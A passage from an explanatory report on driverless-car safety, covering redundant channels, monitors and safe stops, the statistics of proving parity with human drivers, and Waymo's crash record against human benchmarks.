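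The long tail makes shared failures likely for learned components. Two networks trained on the same driving logs lack the same examples, even if one interprets camera images and the other lidar measurements. The Nvidia researchers' tests on rare obstacles, described earlier, offer some indirect evidence. GPT-5.5 and Nvidia's specially trained small model come from different companies, but both did worst on the same category, objects that a car can often pass. This does not show that they fail on the same images. Both models also use camera images, so a camera channel and a lidar channel might share fewer failures.

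Merging all the sensors into one network can make training much slower. In slides titled *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz analyse a simplified case with three sensors that are each wrong independently at a low rate ε. Two are easy to interpret and one, the camera, is hard. Training a separate network for each sensor and taking a vote reduces the error to the order of ε². A single network trained on all three stays at an error of ε for 1/ε times as long as a camera-only network would take to learn, or a thousand times as long if ε is 1 in 1,000. A likely reason is that once the easy sensors give the right answer 99.9% of the time, only about one example in a thousand shows what the camera could add. This analysis supports training the channels separately, but it assumes that their failures are independent, so it cannot be evidence that they are.

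### Monitors and false alarms

Voting works well for yes-or-no questions, but three subsystems that estimate a lane's position may give three different answers. Mobileye instead uses a primary system, a "guardian" that checks the primary's answer, and a fallback whose answer the car uses if the guardian rejects the primary's. The car uses a wrong answer only if the guardian accepts a bad one, or if it rejects the primary's answer and the fallback is wrong. Both cases require at least two of the three to fail. If each fails independently at rate ε, the overall failure rate is at most 3ε².

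TTTech Auto's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4* describes a similar design with a fourth part that decides which output to use. *Runtime Safety Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles* describes another, in which a monitor switches control to a backup controller when the car breaches a safety condition.

A monitor can also look for unfamiliar situations. It might score each scene by how much it differs from the training data, or by how much several networks' predictions about it differ, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more unfamiliar scenes but also causes more false alarms.

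When dangerous situations are rare, a monitor's false alarms easily outnumber its justified ones. Suppose a dangerous unfamiliar situation arises once per million miles, and the monitor detects 99% of such situations but also raises a false alarm once every 10,000 miles. In a million miles, it will raise about one justified alarm and 100 false ones. If the cars stop at every alarm, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would make about 4 justified stops and 400 needless ones each week.

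This monitor is already very good. At ten frames a second and 30 miles per hour, a car processes 12 million frames in 10,000 miles, and only one sets off a false alarm. The monitor would have to go 1.2 billion frames between false alarms for needless stops to be no more common than justified ones.

Whether 100 needless stops are acceptable depends on how dangerous they are. Suppose that without the monitor the car would fail in every such situation and that one failure in ten would be fatal. The car would then cause 10 deaths per 100 million miles, ten times the rounded human rate of 1. With the monitor, which misses 1% of the situations, 0.1 of those deaths would remain. To match the human rate, the roughly 10,000 stops the car makes in that distance could cause at most 0.9 deaths, so no more than about one stop in 11,000 could be fatal.

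Engineers can make false alarms less harmful by having the car slow down first and stop only if the scene remains unclear. They may also be tempted to suppress alarms, as Uber did with its one-second delay before braking. A learned monitor may miss the same cases as the main system, since a strange scene can resemble familiar ones closely enough to get a normal score.

### When stopping is dangerous

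A safe stop lowers *s*, the chance that a failure kills someone. TTTech Auto points out that because a car is on the ground, it can quickly reach a safe place, such as an emergency lane, once it detects a failure. But some roads have no safe place to stop.

In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo car onto US 101 in San Francisco on a rainy morning. Waymo had not approved that car for freeways. It stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 metres past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes what followed, drawing on Waymo's crash report. Four vehicles passed the car safely. After 2 minutes and 18 seconds, an SUV tried to pass it and collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. The truck broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two of the truck's passengers reported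 back pain but declined to go to hospital.

Nothing touched the Waymo car, so this crash would not appear in the company's comparison with human drivers. Waymo excludes such crashes because police records do not count untouched vehicles. That is a fair reason, but the comparison therefore omits one of the main ways a badly placed stop can hurt people.

Deciding whether to move after a collision can be just as hard. In October 2023, a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked hard, but she ended up underneath it. The car then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

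Pulling over is usually a sensible fallback because it clears the lane, but in this case it was safe only if the car had correctly located the woman. A fallback that relies on the same perception as the main system is not an independent safeguard, because the same error can make both fail.

A rule against moving after a collision would have protected her, but it can also cause harm. In November 2025, a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, got out of a moving Waymo car, which braked hard and ran over his foot. The car stayed on his foot for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted it off. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo may have made its cars more cautious about moving after a crash because of what happened with Cruise. Safe stops evidently have their own rare cases, and developers will have even fewer examples of these because cars make such stops much less often than they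 drive normally.

### Remote assistance

A car that has stopped, or is about to, can request remote assistance. A person elsewhere looks at the car's camera images and answers a question or suggests what to do, while the car continues to drive itself. This lets a person judge situations the developer did not anticipate, and one person can serve many cars.

A car at 30 miles per hour travels 440 feet in ten seconds, so a remote assistant who needs that long to answer can't prevent an imminent collision. The car has to recognise the problem and slow down or stop by itself first. Remote assistance therefore depends on the monitor and the safe stop working.

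Remote help also depends on the cars not all needing it at once. Suppose each of 1,000 cars asks for help once every ten hours and each request takes a minute. On average, that would keep fewer than two people busy. If a power cut made every car ask once every five minutes, it would take 200 people. The San Francisco power cut made many cars need help at once and, by disrupting phone networks, made that help harder to get.

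Assistants also make mistakes, as one did in the Austin school bus case, and they may make them in the same situations as the software. The car sends assistants the questions that are hard to answer, so multiplying the software's error rate by the assistant's would underestimate how often both are wrong.

### Narrow operating domains

Restricting where and when the car drives lowers *r*, how often a situation arises. Keeping a car out of a situation 999 times in 1,000 reduces the risk as much as teaching it to handle that situation 999 times in 1,000.

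Limiting where and when the car can drive makes it less useful. A taxi that can't use freeways takes longer on many trips, and one that stops running in snow leaves its passengers to find another way home. Drunk or tired people may then drive themselves on trips the car could have made.

Leaving the operating domain can also be dangerous. The car on US 101 got into difficulty because it had left its domain, and it responded by stopping in a live lane. In March 2026, according to a passenger's account on Reddit, construction led a Waymo car in Miami to the edge of its service area, where it braked suddenly and stopped diagonally across a highway on-ramp. It stayed there for 45 minutes until a tow truck came, and several drivers had to swerve around it. Developers therefore have to prepare a car for some situations outside its domain, such as getting off a freeway it isn't allowed to drive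 on, though not for ordinary driving there.

### Why an aircraft cannot stop

Knight and Leveson mention two systems from the 1980s that show how much a safe stop simplifies design. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg. If their results differed, the signals turned red, and trains could wait while someone found the fault. The Airbus A310 also used two programs to control its slats and flaps, the movable surfaces that give a wing extra lift at low speed. If their results differed by too much, the system disconnected itself, but the aircraft had to continue and land using backup procedures because an aeroplane needs forward speed to stay in the air.

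An aircraft's backup system therefore has to work for much longer than a car's. Suppose a backup system fails once per 10,000 hours. A car that needs it for 30 seconds to pull over has a 1 in 1.2 million chance of losing it in that time. An airliner two hours from the nearest suitable runway has a 1 in 5,000 chance. To match the car, the airliner's backup would have to be 240 times as reliable, with no more than one failure per 2.4 million hours.

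A car's fallback can be much simpler than the system it replaces, because it only has to bring the car to a halt. A pilotless airliner needs a backup that can fly the rest of the trip and then land, possibly in bad weather or at an unfamiliar airport, and landing is far more dangerous per hour than cruising.

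## How much operation it takes to prove parity

No matter how many backups a machine has, someone still has to find out how often the whole system fails. Counting failures in operation works for minor collisions, which are common. But proving parity with human drivers on deaths takes at least hundreds of millions of miles, and no practical test can confirm the failure rates that aviation demands.

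### The failure-free test

Suppose a car has the same small chance *F* of killing someone in every mile, whatever happened in earlier miles. Its chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. The longer the test, the less likely such a car is to get through it. A test without a death therefore supports the claim that the rate is below *F*, with a confidence of

*C* = 1 − (1 − *F*)ⁿ

Solving for the distance gives *n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *F*). When *F* is tiny, ln(1 − *F*) is about −*F*, and for 95% confidence ln(1 − *C*) is about −3. The test therefore takes about 3/*F* miles, a result statisticians call the rule of three. At a rounded rate of 1 death per 100 million miles, that is 300 million miles. For 99% confidence, the test takes about 4.6/*F* miles, or 460 million.

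A confidence of 95% means that a car with a death rate of *F* or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that a car that passes has a 95% chance of being safe. Suppose 1,000 developers each test a car slightly worse than human drivers, and ten others each test a car that never kills anyone. Nearly 50 of the worse cars will pass along with the ten good ones, so about five in six of the cars that pass are more dangerous than human drivers.

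Cars that are safer than human drivers also often fail the test. A car that kills half as many people per mile as human drivers passes only 22% of the time, and one that kills a tenth as many passes 74% of the time.

### Millions of miles for injuries, billions for deaths

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to prove three different things. They used the 2013 American rates of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The times in brackets are for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

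| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine's rate is no higher than the human rate (no failures in the test) | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| What the machine's rate is, to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
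| The machine's rate is lower than the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The 275 million miles come from the rule of three.

Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes many more miles than putting an upper limit on it. A count of *x* deaths has a typical random error of √*x*, so its 95% range extends 1.96√*x* in each direction, or 1.96/√*x* as a share of the count. Reducing that share to 20% requires (1.96/0.2)², or 96 deaths, which at the human rate would occur over 8.8 billion miles.

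For the last row, call the human rate *H* and the machine's improvement *A*, so that the machine's rate is (1 − *A*)*H*. The distance is then

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (1 − *A*) / (*A*²*H*)

The 1.645 limits the chance that a car no better than human drivers passes the test to 5%. The 0.842 gives a car that is 20% better an 80% chance of passing (80% power). Leaving out the 0.842 would cut the required distance to 5 billion miles, but the better car would then fail half the time.

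Because of the *A*² in the formula, a large improvement is far quicker to prove than a small one. The difference between the deaths the machine causes and the deaths human drivers would have caused grows in proportion to the distance driven, while random variation grows only with the square root of that distance. Proving an improvement half as large therefore takes about four times as much driving. The table shows how long this would take a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, roughly what Waymo's did in March 2026.

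| True death rate of the machine | Miles for an 80% chance of proving that it beats human drivers | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| 5% lower | 215 billion | about 1,000 years |
| 20% lower | 11 billion | 54 years |
| 50% lower | 1.8 billion | 9 years |
| 80% lower | 580 million | 3 years |

(The last two rows use an exact calculation, because the formula is unreliable when a test includes only a few deaths.)

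Kalra and Paddock concluded that driving 100 cars was not a practical way to prove a reduction in the death rate of anywhere from 5% to 90%. Fleets have since grown large enough for researchers to prove a very large reduction within a few years, but a car only slightly safer than human drivers would be obsolete long before anyone could prove it was safer.

A regulator could shorten the test by accepting a lower standard. Suppose it would accept a car up to 20% worse than human drivers, and the car is actually 20% better. The gap the test has to detect is then twice as wide as in a test for parity, so the distance required falls from 11 billion miles to under 3 billion. The regulator would have to explain to the public why it had chosen a standard below parity.

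All these figures also treat the human rate as fixed and exactly known, but it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. A car with a death rate 20% below the 1994 level would have been 27% above the 2013 level, so an advantage of that size over human drivers can disappear before the test ends.

Comparing injury rates instead of death rates takes about one-seventieth as much driving, because human drivers cause about 70 reported injuries for each death. A car that is much better than people at avoiding injuries is probably better at avoiding deaths too, but a machine with unusual faults might have a different ratio of injuries to deaths. If it caused half as many injuries as people do but one death for every 30 injuries, it would cause 1.28 deaths per 100 million miles, which is worse than the human rate.

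### What one death does to the test

A single death raises the distance needed for 95% confidence from 3.0/*F* to 4.7/*F*, or from 275 million miles to 435 million at the 2013 rate. A second death raises it to 578 million.

Strictly, the developer should choose one of these tests beforehand. A car exactly at parity has a 5% chance of passing the failure-free test. If the developer can respond to a death by extending the test to 435 million miles, the car's chance of passing one of the two tests is 7.6%. Each further extension raises that chance.

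### Why not use more cars?

The 400 years in RAND's table assume a fleet of 100 cars. Derek Jones, who writes about software engineering, called the figure "just silly" in an exchange quoted in Strigini's mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025). Jones calculated that 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years.

Lorenzo Strigini, who studies software reliability at City St George's, University of London, replied that RAND had asked what a developer can show before mass operation begins, whereas 100,000 cars on public roads are already in mass operation. He compared the developer's problem to certifying airliners. Accident records show that most types of large airliner have been safe, but the regulator has to judge whether a new type will be safe before it has a record.

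Jones is right that large fleets collect evidence quickly, but they expose the public to risk while they do so. His 100,000 cars would drive 625 million miles in the first year. If they were as safe as human drivers, they would kill about seven people. If they were ten times as dangerous and nobody took them off the road, they would kill about 68.

### One failure per billion hours

The rule of three works for hours as well as miles. The aviation limit for catastrophic failures is one per billion hours. To show with 95% confidence that a system meets that limit, engineers would have to run it for 3 billion hours without a catastrophic failure. That would take a single machine about 340,000 years. The world's airline jets flew 78.3 million hours in 2025, and at that rate they would together need 38 years.

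Butler and Finelli made this argument at NASA in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. Engineers testing one copy would expect to wait over a million years to see a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but they doubted that anyone could afford more than ten copies of such expensive equipment. A single failure would also give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

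Backup channels do not remove the problem because, as with Mobileye's subsystems, no practical test can show that they fail independently. Suppose two programs each fail once per 100,000 hours. Even if they failed together a thousand times as often as independence predicts, a 100-year test would have a better than 90% chance of showing no joint failure.

#### Why fixing faults does not rescue the claim

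Developers fix faults as they find them instead of leaving a program unchanged for thousands of years, so its failure rate falls. A reliability-growth model fits a curve to this decline and extends it to estimate the latest version's reliability, which can save a great deal of testing.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. On the fitted curve, each further fix cuts the rate to about a quarter of what it was. If the program handled ten inputs a second, it would need 23 fixes to reach one failure per billion ten-hour flights. But engineers have to see a fault before they can fix it, and the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the six programs in the experiment, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures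 hold only if the curve keeps its shape far beyond the data.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Frequent faults appear early, so later fixes remove faults that rarely caused failures. They cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

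A fix can also add a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse it can make the program. Most growth models assume that fixes work, or that the occasional bad one averages out. Littlewood and Strigini argue that for a system that could kill people, the only way to be sure about the latest fix seems to be to run the program for a long time afterwards without a failure, which means repeating the failure-free test.

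### Nobody starts from ignorance

The strongest reason to doubt these distances is that they are calculated from test driving alone. The rule of three gives the same distance for a car with separately developed braking systems and years of simulation as for a car with neither. As Strigini says, nobody would develop a driverless car without taking many precautions, and those precautions should count as some evidence of safety.

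Bayesian statistics offers a way to count them. An assessor starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence comes in. Littlewood and Strigini first worked out what happens to somebody with no useful prior belief. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To have an even chance of running for another billion hours, it must first be tested for a billion hours without a failure. The Bayesian approach helps only if the assessor has good reasons for a strong prior belief. For example, an assessor who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, but will test for only 1,000, essentially has to believe before the test begins that the system has that chance.

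#### Conservative Bayesian inference

A full Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and few assessors could justify so much detail. If they choose a curve for mathematical convenience, it may include optimistic assumptions that nobody intended. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) develops a version of conservative Bayesian inference that requires much less detail. The assessor states a few beliefs, and the method finds the lowest confidence consistent with them.

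In the main example, the developer's goal is a car 100 times safer than human drivers, and the assessor is 90% confident before road testing that the car meets it. For the other 10%, the method assumes the worst case, which is a car only slightly more dangerous than human drivers. Such a car is more likely to pass the test than a terrible one, which would soon kill someone.

If *θ* is the prior confidence and *ε* is the goal, then after *n* miles without a death the odds that the car is at least as safe as human drivers are no lower than

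*θ* / (1 − *θ*) × e^((*H* − *ε*)*n*)

Raising a prior confidence of 90% to 95% means raising the odds from 9:1 to 19:1, a factor of 2.1, which takes 69 million miles of driving. With a prior confidence of 10%, the odds have to rise by a factor of 171 to reach 95%.

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than people | Miles without a death for 95% confidence in parity |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0 |
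| 90% | 69 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 10% | 476 million |

An assessor who initially gives the system a 50% chance of parity needs almost exactly as many miles as RAND's 275 million. A more sceptical assessor needs many more. One who is already 90% confident of parity needs 69 million, but those miles raise that confidence only to 95%.

The required mileage depends as much on the size of the goal as on the assessor's confidence in it. If the assessor is 90% confident that the car is only 20% safer than people, the test takes about 340 million miles, because such a car is hard to distinguish from one that is slightly worse than people. If the assessor believes only that the car is at parity, no number of miles without a death increases confidence under this method.

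This is deliberately pessimistic, because an assessor might have good reason to think that a car that misses its goal will miss it by a lot. If the assessor puts the remaining 10% of their belief on the car being ten times as dangerous as human drivers, 7 million miles without a death are enough to reach 95% confidence. Road testing quickly rules out very dangerous cars, and most of the remaining distance is needed to rule out cars that are only slightly more dangerous than human drivers.

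With the 90% prior, one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, well above the 435 million that the ordinary test requires after one death. The increase is so large because the assessor's belief allows for a nearly perfect car, and Zhao and colleagues set the lowest possible rate at one death per million billion miles. Such a car would almost never kill anyone, so in the worst case a death is strong evidence that the car is one of the bad ones. A higher minimum rate would reduce this effect, but the assessor would have to justify it.

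In aviation, testing before certification adds almost nothing to a regulator's confidence that a new aircraft will have at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours. If the aircraft flies 10,000 hours without such a failure, this multiplies the odds that it meets the standard by at most 1.00001.

#### Where a strong prior could come from

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior mainly on simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. Engineers can check these by conventional methods if they contain no learned components. The prior could also come from Popov's model of road hazards, described earlier, which calculates an accident rate from the failure rates of separate parts of the car. Popov and colleagues say that many of the figures the model needs can come from ordinary driving data.

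But a 90% belief that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers is a very strong assumption to start from. A developer might try to justify it by pointing to earlier successes. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n* and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). To reach 90%, the developer would need to have already built eight cars, each 100 times safer than human drivers, with no unsuccessful attempts. Confirming that level of safety for one of them with the failure-free test would take 27.5 billion miles.

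Mathematical proof is of limited help because it shows only that a design satisfies a written specification, which may leave out something about the road. Combining several kinds of moderate evidence helps, but Littlewood and Strigini calculate that the improvement is not dramatic. They mention that British nuclear regulators avoided the problem by never accepting a claim that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed other protection. Makers of airliners and driverless cars cannot always add such protection.

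The objection therefore shows that miles are not the only evidence that counts, but it does not show that the missing evidence exists. Tens of millions of miles of road testing can slightly strengthen a case for parity that is already strong and well-founded, but that many miles cannot make up for a weak case.

### What a software update does to the evidence

Every formula so far assumes that the system stays the same, but a driverless car's software changes. At 4 million miles a week, a fleet takes 69 weeks to cover 275 million miles. Suppose its developer releases new software every eight weeks. Each version then covers 32 million miles, and even if nobody dies, the rule of three shows only that its death rate is less than about nine times the human rate.

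Combining the data from all software versions would give a much better figure, but only if no update made the driving less safe. Updates can make it less safe, as when some Waymo cars drove past stopped school buses after an August 2025 release.

During testing with a safety driver, developers often count disengagements, the occasions when a person takes over from the software, and these usually become rarer over time. Zhao and colleagues explain why this trend is useful for planning tests but not for deciding whether a car is safe. Some disengagements are unnecessary, and some dangerous moments pass without one because nobody noticed. As the car improves, the safety driver may also trust it more and pay less attention, so disengagements could fall faster than the danger does. And if the latest update has made the car much worse, a model based on the trend will keep predicting improvement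 until the next failure.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, a 2021 guide to structured safety arguments, advises that growth models alone cannot support a claim about the death rate, and that each software version needs some road testing of its own.

### New cities and unusual days

A record of safe driving is also evidence only about similar driving. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) requires that future use have exactly the same mix of inputs as the record, that engineers have detected every failure, and that nothing unnoticed in the surroundings affect the result.

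In one of his examples, a developer was sure that its software did not depend on GPS signals, but the software soon stopped working properly when assessors switched on a GPS jammer. Years of operation with a good signal would not have revealed the dependence. In another, a particular combination of inputs puts a program into a maintenance mode in which it stops performing its safety function. If that combination never occurred in the recorded operation but occasionally occurs in a new application, the program will fail there, even though the inputs are otherwise the same.

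A new city changes a car's mix of inputs in many ways at once, and so does winter. A developer can also change the mix without modifying the software, for example by adding freeways to the operating domain.

A citywide emergency can also break the earlier assumption that one failure does not make another more likely. Suppose that once every five years, such an emergency causes a fleet of driverless cars to kill ten people in a day. If the fleet drives 4 million miles a week, those ten deaths are nearly all it could cause in five years and still match human drivers. Yet a 300-million-mile test would take about 17 months and have about a three in four chance of including no such emergency, so the cars could pass it without a single death.

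*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to failures that may be related. It finds that more failures require more testing, and that consecutive failures require more testing than the same number spread out.

### What can carry over

Throwing away all the evidence at every update would be wasteful, since most of the car usually stays the same. The more confident an assessor is that an update did no harm, the more of the earlier evidence they can keep.

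Zhao and colleagues worked this out for a car whose first version has driven 69 million miles without a death. With the 90% prior, that is just enough for 95% confidence in parity. The same calculation applies when a car moves from one city to another.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death for 95% confidence in the new version |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
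| 80% | about 170 million |

The last figure is more than twice the mileage the old version needed, even though the assessor thinks the new version is probably at least as safe. This is because the old version had a 90% prior of its own, while confidence in the new one depends on the assumption that it is at least as safe as the old one, which has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the assessor could justify the same 90% prior directly for the new version, it would need only 69 million miles.

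More driving with the old version doesn't make up for a weak link. At 80%, the formula requires about 160 million miles with the new version, however far the old one has driven. At 99%, about 92 million miles with the old version would have been enough for the new one to need none. A developer who updates often may therefore gain more from checking each change thoroughly than from driving more miles before it.

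Zhao and colleagues suggest checks such as running each new version in simulators before release, keeping a library of tests that every version must pass, and restricting how learned components can change during training. These checks are good at catching known problems but less good at showing that an update has created no new problem in a situation nobody thought to include. A confidence of 99% would have to cover those situations too.

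*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a car that stays in one city while the seasons change. An assessor might reasonably believe that a car with a good winter record will be no more likely to fail in summer. The paper's method combines the winter evidence with new evidence from summer to reduce the driving required. A change from summer to winter would be much harder to justify.

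### Expanding in steps

Regulators approve new airliners with far less than 3 billion hours of evidence. One explanation, in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), is that at first they need confidence only in, say, the next six months, when few aircraft are flying, rather than in the type's whole lifetime. If those months pass without a failure, the record supports confidence in another six months with a larger fleet, and so on.

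Developers of driverless cars can do the same. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work by Bishop and colleagues on "confidence bootstrapping", which uses conservative Bayesian inference to estimate the chance of getting through the next stage without a failure. Few people are exposed to the risk at the start, when uncertainty is greatest.

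The formula for someone with no prior belief gives an idea of how fast a fleet could grow. After 100 million miles without a death, the chance that the next 10 million will also pass without one is 100/110, or 91%. For the next 100 million, it is 50%. A developer with good design evidence could claim better odds, but each update or new city would make the earlier miles weaker evidence for the next stage.

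## What the record of driverless cars shows

Waymo is the only operator of driverless cars that publishes data on enough miles for a statistical comparison with human drivers. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had far fewer injury crashes than people would have had over the same distance in those areas. They may also have been in fewer fatal crashes, but the numbers are still too small to be sure.

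### Crashes that injure people

Waymo publishes the percentage difference between its crash rates and those of human drivers, and the number of crashes that difference represents. The table shows the totals calculated from these figures. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them and classifies each by the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside its car.

| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
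|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

(The intervals allow for chance in Waymo's totals but treat the human rate as exact.)

Waymo's percentages for individual cities also imply three serious crashes, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco. This number could be too low, because Waymo relies on police reports to decide whether a crash was serious and marks the crash "unknown" if it can't get a report before publication. If three unknown crashes later proved serious, the total would be six and the reduction would be 90%, with an interval from 77% to 96%.

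At least three later crashes may add to the total. In July a driver in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian, swerved and hit a Waymo car, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). In October a speeding car in Atlanta hit an SUV and then a stationary Waymo car, and two of the speeding car's passengers reported serious injuries (The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's account). Wong's *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (2026) reports that a November crash involving two Waymo cars left one person with life-threatening injuries. If police class all three crashes as serious, the total will double. But at 4 million miles a week, the fleet would have driven about 80 million more miles by the November crash. Human drivers would have about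 17 serious crashes over that distance.

The reductions vary a lot between types of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. They had 7 with pedestrians instead of 93, and 9 with cyclists instead of 65. But they had 88 rear-end crashes, only 48% below the expected 169. These make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The Waymo was probably the car in front in most of them, and a driverless car can do much less to avoid being hit from behind than to avoid hitting the car ahead.

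### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The benchmark comes from a series of papers co-written by Waymo employees. Scanlon and colleagues (2024) took police-reported crashes from state records and estimates of the miles people drive in each area. They kept only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo used, which left out freeways. They then divided the number of crashed vehicles by the miles driven to get a rate for each city. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to eleven types of crash and applied it to 56.7 million driverless miles.

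A citywide average of human crash rates would be unfair to Waymo if its cars spent more time than other drivers in the dangerous parts of town. Chen and colleagues therefore developed an adjustment that weights the human crash rate in each small area by the share of Waymo's driving done there. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If Waymo does 70% of its driving downtown, the adjusted benchmark is 4.8.

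Waymo then corrects the any-injury benchmark for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. It does not correct the serious-injury or airbag-deployment benchmarks, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse in those two comparisons.

The location adjustment has a large effect in some cities. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) gives separate human crash rates from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. These rates cover whole urban areas, exclude freeways and are not adjusted for where Waymo drives. The table applies the 32% correction to the IIHS rates to make them easier to compare with Waymo's. All rates are injury crashes per million miles.

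| City | Waymo's cars | Human drivers, IIHS (corrected) | Human drivers, Waymo | Reduction using IIHS rate | Reduction using Waymo's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.96 | 1.95 | 71% | 71% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.54 | 2.49 | 66% | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 2.09 | 3.25 | 75% | 84% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 1.87 | 6.71 | 64% | 90% |

The two benchmarks agree almost exactly in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is 3.6 times as high as the IIHS rate. Much of that gap probably reflects real differences in danger, since the IIHS rate includes suburbs and Waymo's gives more weight to dense neighbourhoods where crashes are common. Waymo's benchmark should be closer to the risk where its cars drive, but it depends more on modelling. With the IIHS rates, the overall reduction in these four cities would be about 68% instead of 82%.

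The result for serious crashes does not depend on this choice. If San Francisco's benchmark for serious crashes were also 3.6 times too high, the number expected of human drivers would fall from 58 to 34, and the driverless cars' three would still be 91% fewer.

### What outside researchers found

Teoh and colleagues also made their own comparison of crash rates. They reduced 1,692 federal crash reports from all operators between 2021 and 2024 to 977 separate incidents, then removed about a quarter because they happened off public roads, weren't crashes or happened while a person was driving the autonomous car. For each of the rest, they asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the autonomous car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. Only 22% of these crashes met this test.

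Driverless Waymo cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. That is 68% below the human rate of 4.06, with an interval from 60% to 75%. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin. Waymo had only two such crashes in Austin, too few to support any conclusion. It had 25 in San Francisco, so allowing for chance alone, the true reduction there could be anywhere from about 4% to 58%. The unadjusted benchmark is also probably least suitable for San Francisco.

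This study is mostly independent of Waymo, but the mileage comes from the company and the decisions about which crashes people would report are subjective. To check these decisions, the researchers looked for signs of police involvement in the federal reports and found them in 68% of the crashes they had judged reportable and 16% of the others.

The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo have also studied insurance claims, first over 3.8 million miles and then over about 25 million. According to Waymo, the larger study found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general. Compared with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%. By these figures, drivers of newer cars have only about a fifth fewer injury claims than drivers in general, so Koopman is right that a new car has an advantage over the average one, but that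 advantage explains little of Waymo's record. EVwire reports that another Swiss Re study found similar drops in liability claims as Waymo moved into new cities.

Journalists at Understanding AI read Waymo's reports on 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 12 more, someone hit a stopped Waymo from another direction, and in 12 others someone ran into a moving one. Two crashes involved no contact with the Waymo, including the one that happened after a Waymo stopped on US 101.

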